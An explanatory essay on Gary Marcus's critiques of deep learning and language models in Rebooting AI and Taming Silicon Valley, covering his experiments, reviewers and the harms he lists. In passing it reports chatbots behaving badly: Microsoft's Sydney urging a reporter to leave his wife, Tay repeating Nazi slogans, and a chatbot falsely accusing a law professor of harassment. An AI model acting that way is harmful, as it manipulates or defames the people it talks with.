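# Gary Marcus's Rebooting AI and Taming Silicon Valley: doubting AI's abilities while warning of its dangers

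## Gary Marcus and his two books on AI

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of how the technology industry builds artificial intelligence. He thinks systems such as ChatGPT are unreliable and far from general intelligence. He also thinks they are dangerous enough that governments should regulate them strictly. Since September 2026 he has wanted companies to stop building them, or at least stop releasing them, until somebody can make them trustworthy.

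Marcus has made this case in two books for general readers. *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with Davis, set out doubts about AI's abilities three years before ChatGPT was released. *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), which Marcus wrote alone, is darker and is about ChatGPT and its competitors.

### Basic terms

Much of what Marcus says depends on the difference between two ways of building AI. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules, variables and stored facts. MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015), a profile of Marcus, uses birds as an example. A programmer stores the fact that birds can fly and tells the computer that a starling is a bird, and the computer deduces that starlings can fly. But penguins, caged birds and birds with broken wings cannot fly, each for a different reason, and the people who tried to write down all such exceptions found the job unmanageable.

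Deep learning does without the written rules. Engineers build a neural network, which is a large set of simple connected units arranged in many layers, and feed it examples. After each batch a procedure strengthens some connections and weakens others, until the network's outputs fit the examples. What the network ends up with is a store of statistical patterns. As MIT Technology Review described the method in 2015, a network could learn to sort flying birds from flightless ones, but only after millions of pictures, and with no knowledge of why a given bird stays on the ground. (A chatbot of 2026 will explain the penguin's wing at any length you like. Whether the explanation amounts to knowledge is one of the things Marcus and his opponents disagree about.)

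A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. In a World Science Festival conversation, Marcus said that these models approximate how people use words, and that the approximation improves with more data. Generative AI is the broader category of systems that produce text, images, sound or code, most of which are built around an LLM or a similar network.

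A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no source. Marcus gives the example, among others, of a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor in Washington of sexual harassment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with flexible competence across most intellectual tasks. People draw the line in different places, so some disagreements about whether AGI is near are really about its definition. Marcus has consistently argued that LLMs alone will not get there and that developers will have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. He repeated this view on stage in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026).

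### From children's verbs to robot start-ups

Marcus learned to program at eight. At fifteen he wrote a Latin-to-English translator on a Commodore 64, which got him into college two years early. According to MIT Technology Review, the difficulty of translation persuaded him that nobody would reproduce intelligence in a machine without understanding much more about the human mind. So he studied the mind, first at Hampshire College and then, from age 19, at MIT, where the psychologist Steven Pinker supervised his doctorate.

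The subject of that work is related to AI. In 1986 a group of researchers showed how to train neural networks far more effectively than before, and one of the tasks they gave the networks was forming the past tense of English verbs. They argued that large enough networks of this kind could reproduce intelligence in general. Pinker disagreed, citing children's mistakes as evidence. Small children say "breaked" and "goed". They are unlikely to have learned these words from adults, so they seem to have learned a rule (add "-ed") and to be applying it where it doesn't belong, while they learn the exceptions one by one. Pinker gave Marcus, his new student, a yes-or-no question to test on recordings of three children. A few days later Marcus came back with an analysis of 25 children that tested half a dozen hypotheses.

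Marcus received his doctorate in 1993. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he drew the general conclusion that the mind learns from examples, somewhat as a neural network does, but also forms rules and reasons with them, which is how a child learns so much from so little data. Nearly everything he has since said about AI builds on this view, including his complaint that deep learning supplies only half of what a mind needs.

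In 2014 Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who works on reasoning with probabilities. Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, reported that the firm vowed to surpass the deep learning systems of Google and Facebook. Marcus had told MIT Technology Review that its algorithms learned from small amounts of data and had clearly beaten deep learning on several tasks that suited deep learning well. He would not describe the products because he feared a larger company would take the idea. Uber bought the firm in December 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You've Never Heard Of*, noted that it had 15 staff and had reportedly never published research or offered a product, so outsiders had little evidence for checking his claim. Marcus became director of Uber's new AI laboratory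 but left the post the following March, staying on as a special adviser, according to Fortune's *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017).

While writing *Rebooting AI*, Marcus decided that robotics was a good place to attack the problems the book described. So in 2019 he started his second company, Robust.AI, with three others and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Crowe (2019) gives an example of what they had in mind in *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots*. If a deep learning program in a household robot cannot tell whether an object is a bed or a couch, a second program that stores plain facts about houses can infer that an object in a living room is probably a couch. Marcus, then chief executive, told Crowe that he had never called deep learning useless and regarded it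 as "just one tool among many".

So Marcus has had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the idea that deep learning needs a supplement. It is unclear how much of the financial stake remains. RoboBusiness, a robotics conference, now lists Anthony Jules, another founder, as chief executive of Robust.AI, while Aspen Digital's undated biography, *Gary Marcus*, lists Marcus as executive chairman. The stake is a reason to check his claims about deep learning against other people's measurements, but it is a poor explanation for why he makes them, because he had published the same view in 2001, thirteen years before he had a company.

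He is now mainly a writer and campaigner. On 16 May 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the World Economic Forum's *Gary Marcus* profile, he founded and heads a Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI. Most of his arguments now appear first in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which has more than 123,000 subscribers.

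### Rebooting AI

Pantheon published *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* in 2019. Marcus's co-author, Ernest Davis, is a professor of computer science at New York University. He specialises in commonsense reasoning, the problem of getting a machine to know things everyone knows, such as that refrigerators are usually in kitchens.

*Rebooting AI* has eight chapters, from "Mind the Gap" to "Trust". It first covers the stakes and the limits of deep learning, followed by why computers still read so badly and why nobody has a robot housekeeper yet (in "Where's Rosie?", named after the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*). It then turns to what engineers could learn from human psychology, and to common sense.

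The opening chapter of *Rebooting AI* describes the gap between what the public had heard about AI and what AI could do. In 2019, AI's famous successes were mostly in games. Programs had won at chess and Go, and a computer had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, Marcus and Davis argued that these were closed systems with fixed rules. The real world is open-ended, so a quiz victory was no sign that driverless cars or superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) were about to arrive. They proposed building in common sense and deep understanding and relying less on ever larger collections of data.

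Rebooting AI came out in 2019, before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. Marcus and Davis were writing about deep learning in general, as engineers then used it in cars, household robots and programs that read text, so the book's examples predate today's chatbots. Their general claim, that pattern-learning without explicit knowledge will stay unreliable, also applies to chatbots, but as a prediction that evidence since 2019 can support or count against.

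*Rebooting AI* is also hopeful. According to the publisher's summary, it suggests that nobody need worry about "machine overlords" if people are wise along the way. Marcus was still hopeful five years later, when he wrote that trustworthy AI would transform society once it arrived.

### Taming Silicon Valley

*Taming Silicon Valley* is shorter and angrier than *Rebooting AI*. MIT Press published it as a 240-page paperback with the subtitle *How We Can Ensure That AI Works for Us*. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) gives the publication date as 17 September 2024. The publicity on Leigh Bureau's *Taming Silicon Valley* page places the book in the tradition of Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* and Abbie Hoffman's *Steal This Book*, as a pamphlet meant to get its readers to act.

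In the introduction to *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus names four problems. Generative AI is deeply flawed, because it produces truth and falsehood in the same confident tone. The companies that sell it talk about responsibility but don't act responsibly. They and the press exaggerate what it can do. And a few firms are gathering so much power that he calls the result an oligarchy. The complaints about reliability and exaggeration carry over from *Rebooting AI* (2019). The first part of the new book covers the technology, the second covers the conduct and power of the companies, and the third covers policy. In the third part he makes eleven demands of government, though the book's publicity mentions eight suggestions. An epilogue tells readers how they can help.

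The first part of *Taming Silicon Valley* applies Marcus's earlier criticisms of AI to newer products. In a chapter excerpt, Marcus (2024) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for rhymes with "some" and getting a sentence that ended in "hillside". He argues that engineers know how to build these systems but cannot say what one will do at a given moment. He adds that companies often fix the particular errors that critics publicise, but similar ones then appear elsewhere. Publishers Weekly's review of the book cites another of his examples, in which ChatGPT told him that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. These examples come from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 and don't show whether later models still make comparable mistakes.

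Marcus's mood changed between the two books, by his own account mostly because of how the companies behaved. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which was repeating Nazi slogans in less than a day, and Microsoft switched it off at once. Google kept a chatbot called LaMDA in-house for years because it was not reliable enough. Marcus approved of both decisions, and until early 2023 he thought the large firms were handling AI sensibly. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, known as Sydney, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Marcus expected Microsoft to withdraw it, but the company made some small changes and kept it running.

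The two books fit together because Marcus became alarmed when companies had begun to put machines he considered unreliable in front of a hundred million people, not because he had decided the machines were cleverer than he used to think.

Reviewers disagreed about how well *Taming Silicon Valley* argued for its warnings. In a starred review, Kirkus Reviews called the book an important contribution but found some of the proposals more hopeful than realistic. *AI in the Crosshairs*, in the Washington Free Beacon, called it a polemic full of one-sided and unsupported assertions. "Polemic" seems fair. The introduction moves from faked pornography to election fraud to accidental war within a few pages, often citing a single news story for each, and is best read as an advocate's brief. Its claims may still be true, but each needs checking on its own.

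### The question the two books raise

In 2024 Marcus wrote that he did not think people should stop building AI. On 9 September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a pause and a public boycott until the leading companies reformed. He does not want a permanent ban. The pause would cover what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align (get to pursue what its makers or users intend). Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that a month later Marcus warned on Fox Business that AI would cause deaths and that the industry could not be left to regulate itself.

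His opinion of the technology had not improved. In the September post he wrote that the trouble with present machines is that they are "too unreliable", not that they are "too smart". He also distinguished extinction from catastrophe, which discussions of AI risk often conflate. He considers extinction, the death of all humans, very unlikely, but he sees catastrophe, mass harm that humanity survives, as a real danger. His examples include engineered pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on critical infrastructure. His p(doom), the field's slang for the probability a person gives to AI ending or permanently ruining humanity, is low, but his "p(dystopia)" is high.

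Marcus doubts AI's abilities but warns of its dangers, which is an unusual combination. In *'We Have to Get It Right'*, the notes to a podcast interview about the second book, Harris and Raskin divide people into those who expect machines smarter than most humans soon and those who expect the technology to stall. They put Marcus in the second group, but report his view that society is badly unprepared for the risks however fast AI progresses. Many people fear an AI catastrophe because they expect AI to become extremely capable. Marcus rejects that expectation for the systems now on sale but still shares much of the fear. Can someone consistently hold that these systems are far from general intelligence and that they threaten serious harm?

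## Why Marcus says deep learning and language models cannot be trusted

Marcus worked out his main reason for distrusting ChatGPT in the 1990s, about 25 years before ChatGPT existed. He used networks with a few dozen units and the task of copying, which is so easy that people hardly notice they are doing it.

### Copying even and odd numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, was arguing with psychologists who hoped to explain the mind with neural networks alone and to eliminate rules and variables from the theory. He wanted to know whether a network would extend a simple pattern the way people do. A small version of his test, which he used later in *The Algebraic Mind*, looks like this:

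| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People consistently told Marcus that the missing output was 1111. As binary numbers, the four training examples are even, because they end in 0, and the test item is odd.

Given 1111, Marcus's networks generally answered 1110. In the 1998 experiment the strings had ten digits, and the network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, it turned the final 1 of an odd number into a 0. He tried changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples, but none of these changes helped.

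The cause is in the arithmetic of training. Each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit, and what the network learns is a set of weights, the strengths of the connections between units. After each example the training procedure (back-propagation) changes the weight of the connection from a unit $a$ to an output unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta \, x_a \,(t_j - o_j)\, o_j (1 - o_j)$$

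Here $x_a$ is the activity of unit $a$, $o_j$ is what the output unit produced, $t_j$ is what it should have produced, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets the learning speed. The formula for connections further back also contains the activity of the sending unit.

If the network is trained only on even numbers, the last input unit is always 0. Multiplying by 0 makes the weight change 0, so the connections leading out of that unit keep their random starting weights. Meanwhile, the last output unit's target is always 0, so it learns to produce 0. Its formula doesn't include the targets of the other nine output units, so their success at copying doesn't carry over. The output units influence one another a little through the hidden units they share, but each still has to learn separately what to do with the hidden units' signals. Marcus called this property training independence.

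He also distinguished new inputs inside the "training space" from those outside it. An input is inside if each of its features appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. In the table, 0110 is inside although it isn't one of the examples, and 1111 is outside because no example had a 1 at the end. Marcus accepted that networks often generalise well inside the space, but his proof was about inputs outside it.

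More practice of the same kind doesn't cure the problem. Marcus taught a network to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, and then taught it to reverse strings using even numbers only. It still failed to reverse the odd ones. He ran a similar test on the psychologist Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicted the next word in a sentence, the same task that engineers now use to train LLMs. After "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", a person who reads "a blicket is a" will continue with "blicket". The network sometimes offered "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes nothing much. Marcus argued that you could train it on 999 words in this way and it would still fail on the thousandth. (Any current LLM completes the blicket sentence without trouble.)

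The network's answer of 1110 was a reasonable guess from the data, since the last digit was never 1 in training, and Marcus didn't call it a mistake. He objected that people guess differently, which makes the network a poor theory of how people think. This limits what the experiment can show about trust, because a machine can differ from a person and still be reliable. The trouble comes when someone sees the machine copy a thousand numbers, assumes it has grasped copying, and relies on it for the next one.

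### What a rule does differently

Marcus (2003) describes the alternative in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of the paperback of *The Algebraic Mind*. A person who looks at the table seems to form the rule f(x) = x, where the variable x stands for any string. To apply the rule, you replace x with the new string. This works even if you have never seen that string before, because the rule contains no list of the strings you have seen.

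Marcus uses buckets to explain how a physical device could copy x into y. One bucket stands for x and another for y, and you copy by pouring the first into the second. If x needs several buckets (one for quarters, one for dimes and so on), you do the same with each of them in parallel. A computer copies a number in the same way, bit by bit, so it will copy a 1 in the last place even if that place has only ever held a 0. The network in the experiment has nothing that makes it treat every place alike.

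He concentrated on functions like copying, or adding "-ing" to a verb, because each new input needs a new output, which can't be recalled from memory. There is some evidence that people have this ability very early. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of three-word "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then played sentences made of new words, and the babies looked longer at the speaker for sentences that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than for ones that followed it ("wo fe wo"). But people don't always generalise so freely. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback people got while pointing at one or two spots with a computer mouse, people adjusted their aim near those spots and much less elsewhere.

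Marcus says plainly that he did not prove neural networks incapable of following rules. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 1.0 copies any number you give it. The unit is the variable, and its activity is the value. Marcus counts such a network as a way of building a rule out of neurons. He thought the brain probably did something similar, and his disagreement was with people who wanted networks to replace rules altogether.

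Two later papers show how much a network's ability to generalise depends on its design. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) contains a more general proof about learning whether two things are the same. Suppose a network learns from two-letter words that AA and BB are good and AB is bad, and never sees the letters Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z wherever they come second leaves the training data unchanged but turns YY into YZ. A learner for which unused letters are interchangeable must therefore give YY and YZ the same rating, although only YY is a matching pair. The proof covers ordinary networks that have a separate unit for each letter. In the paper's experiments, networks generalised partially when they used a distributed encoding, in which letters share units.

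*Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2021) returned to even and odd binary numbers, using five digits, and found that a network can copy the odd ones if it shares weights. The network applies the same small set of connections at each position in the string, so whatever it learns about the first digit also holds for the last. Marcus could reply that the designers had built in the instruction to treat every position alike, which is what he had said was missing. That seems right to me about the digits, but the result weakens the case for adding a separate symbolic system, since a modest change to the network was enough.

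LLM designers also share weights across the positions in a text, so the 1998 proof doesn't apply to them as it stands. That leaves the weaker, more general claim that a network gets less dependable as its inputs get less like its training examples. *Rebooting AI* rests on that claim.

### The argument of Rebooting AI

Marcus and Davis begin with three gaps that explain why people think AI is further along than it is. The gullibility gap, as Prometheus Root's summary of the book describes it, is that people can't reliably tell a machine from a person, especially when the machine does one task well. The illusory progress gap is mistaking success on an easy problem, such as chess, for progress on a hard one, such as driving through a city. The robustness gap is the assumption that a system that works some of the time will work all of the time after a bit more engineering. *Should we be worried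 about the prospect of AI superintelligence*, cur.at's notes on the book and on a talk Marcus gave about it, describes the products of the day as "digital idiot savants", such as software that reads bank cheques and does little else.

They then give three complaints about deep learning itself. It is greedy, meaning it needs enormous amounts of data. It is opaque because what a network has learned is a mass of numerical weights, so an engineer who finds a fault can't look up the line of code that caused it. It is also brittle. Marcus and Davis said in InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI* that a self-driving car trained in one city may do badly in another, and that a program trained to read black print on white may struggle with white on black. Changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network misidentify its contents.

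Marcus had already made most of these points in his essay *Deep Learning* (2018), which listed ten problems. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) picks out some of them, including that deep learning cannot inherently tell causation from correlation, has trouble with hierarchical structure (such as phrases inside phrases), and assumes a largely stable world.

The most detailed part of the case is about reading. In the fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis use a passage from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy*. Nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it.

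Wilder doesn't explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, and a child doesn't need her to. Mr. Thompson had assumed his wallet was there, Almanzo's question made him doubt it, and slapping the pocket was a quick way to check. To follow this, you have to know that people can drop things without noticing, that they keep wallets in pockets and money in wallets, that they care about money, and that you can often feel through cloth whether a pocket is empty. You also have to keep track of what Mr. Thompson believed before and after Almanzo spoke.

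In November 2018 Marcus and Davis gave the story to the leading model on the Allen Institute for AI's website and asked it four questions. It got two right, but it answered "What was in the pocketbook?" with "counted the money" and said Mr. Thompson had found the wallet.

They got similar results from Google's Talk to Books, which compared a question with sentences from 100,000 books and returned the twenty closest in meaning. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", the share fell to one in ten. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none of the answers named Judas. The facts in the question were the same each time, so a reader who knew the story would have given the same answer.

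They argue that a reader builds what psychologists call a cognitive model, a record of who and what is in the story, where everything is and what has happened to it. This is a world model applied to a text. The reader can use it to answer questions that the text doesn't answer explicitly, including what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket. Google Translate had no such record. It translated a French sentence about eating an avocado for lunch as one about eating a lawyer, because *avocat* means both and people write about lawyers more often.

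Marcus and Davis are fairly careful about what a single mistake proves. They report in a footnote that Google Translate got one of their examples wrong in August 2018 but right by March 2019. The error came back when they left off the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer". They expected this pattern to continue as long as the basic method stayed the same, and Marcus later made nearly the same complaint about chatbots.

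### Robots, common sense and the proposed cure

A program that misreads *Farmer Boy* does no harm, but a robot can, because it acts on its mistakes. Marcus and Davis's example for InfoQ was a robot waiter at a party, which should know not to hand a guest a broken wine glass even if nobody has told it so. You could add a rule about broken glasses, but you would then need others for dirty glasses and for a glass with a wasp in it. A waiter who knows what glasses are for and that sharp edges cut lips doesn't need a separate rule for each case.

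According to Nicholas Meverel, who reviewed *Rebooting AI* for the *University Bookman*, Marcus and Davis want a robot to work out five things: where it is, what is happening around it, what to do now, how to do it, and what to plan for the longer term. Deep learning helps with some of this, such as recognising the glass in a camera image, but the waiter's problem comes after the glass has been recognised.

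So where could the missing knowledge come from? Marcus and Davis look at the human mind, and draw eleven lessons from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. They don't suggest that engineers copy the brain. They want machines to have some abilities that people have and that deep learning lacked in 2019, such as the following:

- People build the meaning of a sentence out of the meanings of its parts, which linguists call compositionality. "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth" refers to two bodies and a length, and you can understand it the first time you hear it.
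- People keep track of individuals. Psychologists call the mental record of one object and its properties an object file.
- People don't start from nothing. Marcus and Davis think evolution supplied some of the basic framework into which a child's experience fits.

Marcus and Davis think the framework should begin with time, space and causality, and most of their examples involve one of the three. A person told that Ella Fitzgerald was still singing in 1990 and would have turned 100 in April 2017 can infer that she was alive in 1960. WolframAlpha, a question-answering program with a huge store of facts, had the dates of her birth and death but answered "No" when asked, because it interpreted the question as whether she was alive now. It also gave the distance from San Diego to the Mexican border as 1,144 miles, because it measured to the middle of Mexico. Causality matters when a waiter has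 to foresee what a broken glass will do.

WolframAlpha is an awkward example for anyone who thinks explicit facts are the answer, because it had them. Marcus and Davis accept this. They write that symbolic AI is good at compositionality and useful for building cognitive models, but "mediocre at best at learning", and that language is too complicated to write down entirely by hand. Deep learning has the opposite strengths, so they want a hybrid of the two.

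The word "not" provides the simplest illustration. Someone asked Siri for a fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's and got a list of three McDonald's. Statistics don't help much here, because people don't describe Burger King as "not McDonald's" often enough for a network to learn the association. An ordinary program can list nearby fast food restaurants and remove the McDonald's branches. In a hybrid system, a network could interpret the request, and an ordinary program would then filter the list.

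Marcus and Ernest Davis summarised their full remedy for InfoQ in four parts. Engineers should build some basic knowledge of time, space and causality into programs, and probably of objects and people too. Programs should be able to reason explicitly about how concepts relate. They should draw on a general body of knowledge in every task, instead of learning each task separately. And they should add to that knowledge by watching the world and acting in it.

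### What reviewers made of it

The blurbs on the book's website were glowing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought Marcus and Davis had provided "a compelling path" towards robust AI. Rodney Brooks praised the book too, although he was Marcus's business partner at Robust.AI.

Kyunghyun Cho, who had helped to develop neural machine translation, was less impressed. In *a short note on "Rebooting AI" by Marcus & Davis*, he wrote that he wanted to balance the praise with a machine learning researcher's opinion. He found the book "relatively light", given its title and its authors, both of whom he knew. He pointed out that machine learning researchers had discovered and published most of the failures in it, and were trying to fix them. Marcus and Davis had found the others by trying out products by hand, and he was uneasy about a scientific argument that rested on a few chosen examples.

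His complaint about who found the failures is about credit and doesn't make them any less real. The complaint about chosen examples is more serious. Four questions about Almanzo are enough to show that a program isn't fully reliable, but they don't show how often it fails, or whether it fails because it lacks a cognitive model or for a more ordinary reason, such as too little training data. To find that out, you would need a large set of questions, picked in advance, and preferably two systems that differed only in whether they had the model.

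Cho also thought the book offered no clear or even verifiable way to reboot AI. Where it discussed what AI needed, he kept finding phrases like "seems to" and "will need to". He found the researcher Yejin Choi more convincing about common sense when she showed him her latest work. He didn't say the book's proposals were wrong, and he would have recommended it to his parents, but not to other researchers.

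This objection seems fair. "Build in causality" is a goal, and an engineer who agreed with the whole book would still not know how to achieve it. Marcus and Davis had conceded part of the point. They told InfoQ that getting common sense into programs had turned out to be very difficult, and in the reading chapter they promised only to sketch some of the steps. Marcus went further the following February in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which set out four steps: a hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge (some of it built in), reasoning, and cognitive models. The paper is more specific than the book, but it is still a research programme, with no working system that Cho could have tested.

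Meverel had a deeper worry. He agreed with everything Marcus and Davis said against deep learning and thought that it applied to their own remedy too. Consider asking a robot to pick up a mess. Whether something is a mess depends on what the room is for, which depends on what the people in it want to do, and soon the robot needs a grasp of the whole of human life. Meverel doubted that explicit facts could ever capture this, and recommended the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had made the case against earlier AI. (*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* had compared Marcus himself to Dreyfus the year before the book came out.)

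Part of Meverel's argument is out of date. He wrote that algorithms couldn't handle a reply like "It's going great" at all, but chatbots now handle such replies easily, whether or not they understand them. His point about messes is still a problem for anyone who hopes to write down common sense. Marcus and Davis come closest to answering it in the fourth part of their remedy, in which the machine learns most of what it knows and engineers supply only the framework.

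### From Google Translate to ChatGPT

LLMs answer open-ended questions about almost anything, which Marcus and Davis had described as far beyond the systems of 2019. Marcus concluded that the gullibility gap had widened, because LLMs write so fluently that people assume they have a model of the world. He thinks they don't have one, or at least not a reliable one.

Marcus's argument starts from how an LLM produces text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for fragments of words) based on the words so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In basic training, engineers adjust the model's weights so that the words that actually came next in the training text get a higher probability. A continuation that people have often written therefore scores well whether it is true or false. Later rounds of training reward helpful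 and accurate answers, but the model still produces them by choosing likely words.

The likely word is usually the true one when a fact appears in thousands of documents, but when a fact is obscure, the network still has to produce something, so it produces what usually appears in similar sentences. In a 2025 newsletter post, Marcus gives the example of ChatGPT describing the actor Harry Shearer as British, though Wikipedia correctly says he was born in Los Angeles. Marcus argues that an LLM has no object file for Shearer that stores his birthplace. Instead, it has statistics about many comic actors and mixes up their details. This would also explain why hallucinations sound so confident, since the machine goes through the same steps whether the result is true or false.

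In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus had tested the same idea on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. He gave it a sentence about leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and not having picked them up yet, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered that they were at "my mom's house". A cognitive model with one entry for the clothes and one for their location would have been enough to answer correctly. Later LLMs get this question right, so the example isn't evidence about them, but it shows what Marcus means by a world model and why he thinks fluency can't replace one.

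Marcus's critics reply that an LLM may build a world model as it learns to predict text. It is easier to predict the last line of a detective story, for example, if you know who did it. Marcus accepts that networks pick up fragments of a world model, but disputes that the fragments are stable enough to rely on. He has pointed out that chatbots could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves partway through a game, which shouldn't happen if they were keeping accurate track of the board. Much of the disagreement is over whether prediction alone can produce a good enough world model or whether developers need to build one in.

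### Why he doesn't expect scale to fix it

Many researchers expected hallucinations to fade as companies trained larger networks on more text, because the error in predicting the next word falls quite smoothly as the network, the data and the computing power grow. This pattern is known as the scaling laws.

In a 2022 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that the scaling laws are observations about the past, like the old rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every couple of years, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to hold. The laws also measure how well a model predicts the next word, which can improve without a proportional improvement in its ability to tell truth from falsehood.

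Marcus also draws on his older work, in which the network that learned "a rose is a rose" from 999 words was no better prepared for the thousandth, because more examples of the same kind did not fix the cause of the failure. He thinks LLMs have a version of this problem, and that extra data pushes the errors towards rarer cases without removing them. Since rare cases come up all the time, he expects users to keep running into errors.

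But Marcus is making a prediction here, whereas in 1998 he had a proof. A larger training set leaves fewer questions that are unlike anything in it, and a system whose errors become rare enough may be good enough for most purposes, even if its method never changes. How far this has happened by 2026 has to be measured.

### AlphaFold and the neurosymbolic alternative

Marcus's alternative to scale is the hybrid from *Rebooting AI*, now usually called neurosymbolic AI. Before writing about Harry Shearer, such a system would look up his birthplace in a database with an entry for each person. The network would still do what networks are good at, such as working out what the user wants and putting the answer into good English. A symbolic part would store the facts, apply rules to them and check the draft. Chatbots that search the web or run code in the middle of an answer already do some of this,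 and Marcus considers them a step in his direction.

His best-known example of success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold is a more useful example for Marcus than any chatbot because it solved a serious scientific problem and its designers built much knowledge into it. In the version that made it famous, conventional search software first collects related proteins from databases. The network then works with explicit positions and rotations for each part of the chain, and a physics program can tidy up the result.

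Whether this makes AlphaFold neurosymbolic is debatable. Its core is a deep network trained on known protein structures, and many researchers would call it a triumph of deep learning with a well-chosen design. It doesn't draw conclusions from sentences or apply rules about the world the way the old symbolic programs did. Marcus uses the term broadly enough to include nearly any network that works with built-in structured representations, which leaves his opponents less to disagree with.

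AlphaFold partly provides the demonstration that Cho wanted. It is good evidence that built-in structure helps a network when engineers know what the structure is, as they do for molecules in space. It is much weaker evidence for the remedy in *Rebooting AI*, because protein folding is a well-defined problem with thousands of known answers to learn from, while the waiter's task at the party has neither advantage.

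## The harms Taming Silicon Valley warns of, and what has happened since

When Marcus and Davis wrote about the robot waiter in 2019, nobody had one, so they had to imagine its mistakes. *Taming Silicon Valley* is about products people were already using. In its third chapter, Marcus lists what he calls the twelve biggest immediate threats of generative AI. It helps to group them by how the harm happens and what kind of machine it requires.

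| How the harm comes about | Threats on the list | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses the system on purpose | Political disinformation; market manipulation; nonconsensual deepfakes; accelerating crime | A cheap system with fluent or realistic output |
| Someone misuses the system on purpose | Cybersecurity and bioweapons | A capable system, for anything beyond routine attacks |
| The system makes a mistake | Accidental misinformation; defamation; bias and discrimination; overreliance on unreliable systems | A fluent, careless system that is right often enough for people to trust it |
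| The makers leave other people with the cost | Privacy and data leaks; intellectual property taken without consent; environmental costs | Any large system, good or bad |

AI's tendency to invent things is a serious defect in a reference work, but it is useful to a propagandist, or to someone who clones a child's voice to fake a kidnapping. Before his Senate appearance, Marcus had a friend use ChatGPT to write a story in which space aliens conspire with Congress to keep humanity on one planet. It took a few minutes, and the result included invented FBI officials and a made-up quotation from Elon Musk.

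Of the harms on the list, bioweapons fit least well with Marcus's view that LLMs are unreliable. Someone trying to grow a virus needs instructions that work, and one wrong step, stated confidently, can ruin weeks of effort. Cyberattacks vary. A phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving up a password, mostly needs good prose, but breaking into a well-defended network takes skill.

The harm from accidental errors also depends on chatbots having some ability. Marcus writes that chatbots are right often enough to lull people into complacency. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would do little damage, because people would soon give up on it. So better models don't necessarily reduce this harm, because people check them less even though they make fewer mistakes.

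The list omits extinction and unemployment, although Marcus writes about unemployment in the introduction. Matt Berkowitz, a statistician who reviewed the book on Goodreads, noted with approval that the list leaves out extinction.

### Why Marcus expects no restraint from the companies

Economists use the term "negative externality" for harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Marcus told Hendrix that generative AI reminds him of when factories dumped chemicals in the river and left everyone else to deal with them. The company collects subscription fees, while a teenager whose classmates have made fake nudes of her, or an illustrator whose style a program now imitates, gets no compensation. Some of the harm occurs before a product goes on sale. Marcus cites a *Time* investigation which found that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to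 screen deeply disturbing material.

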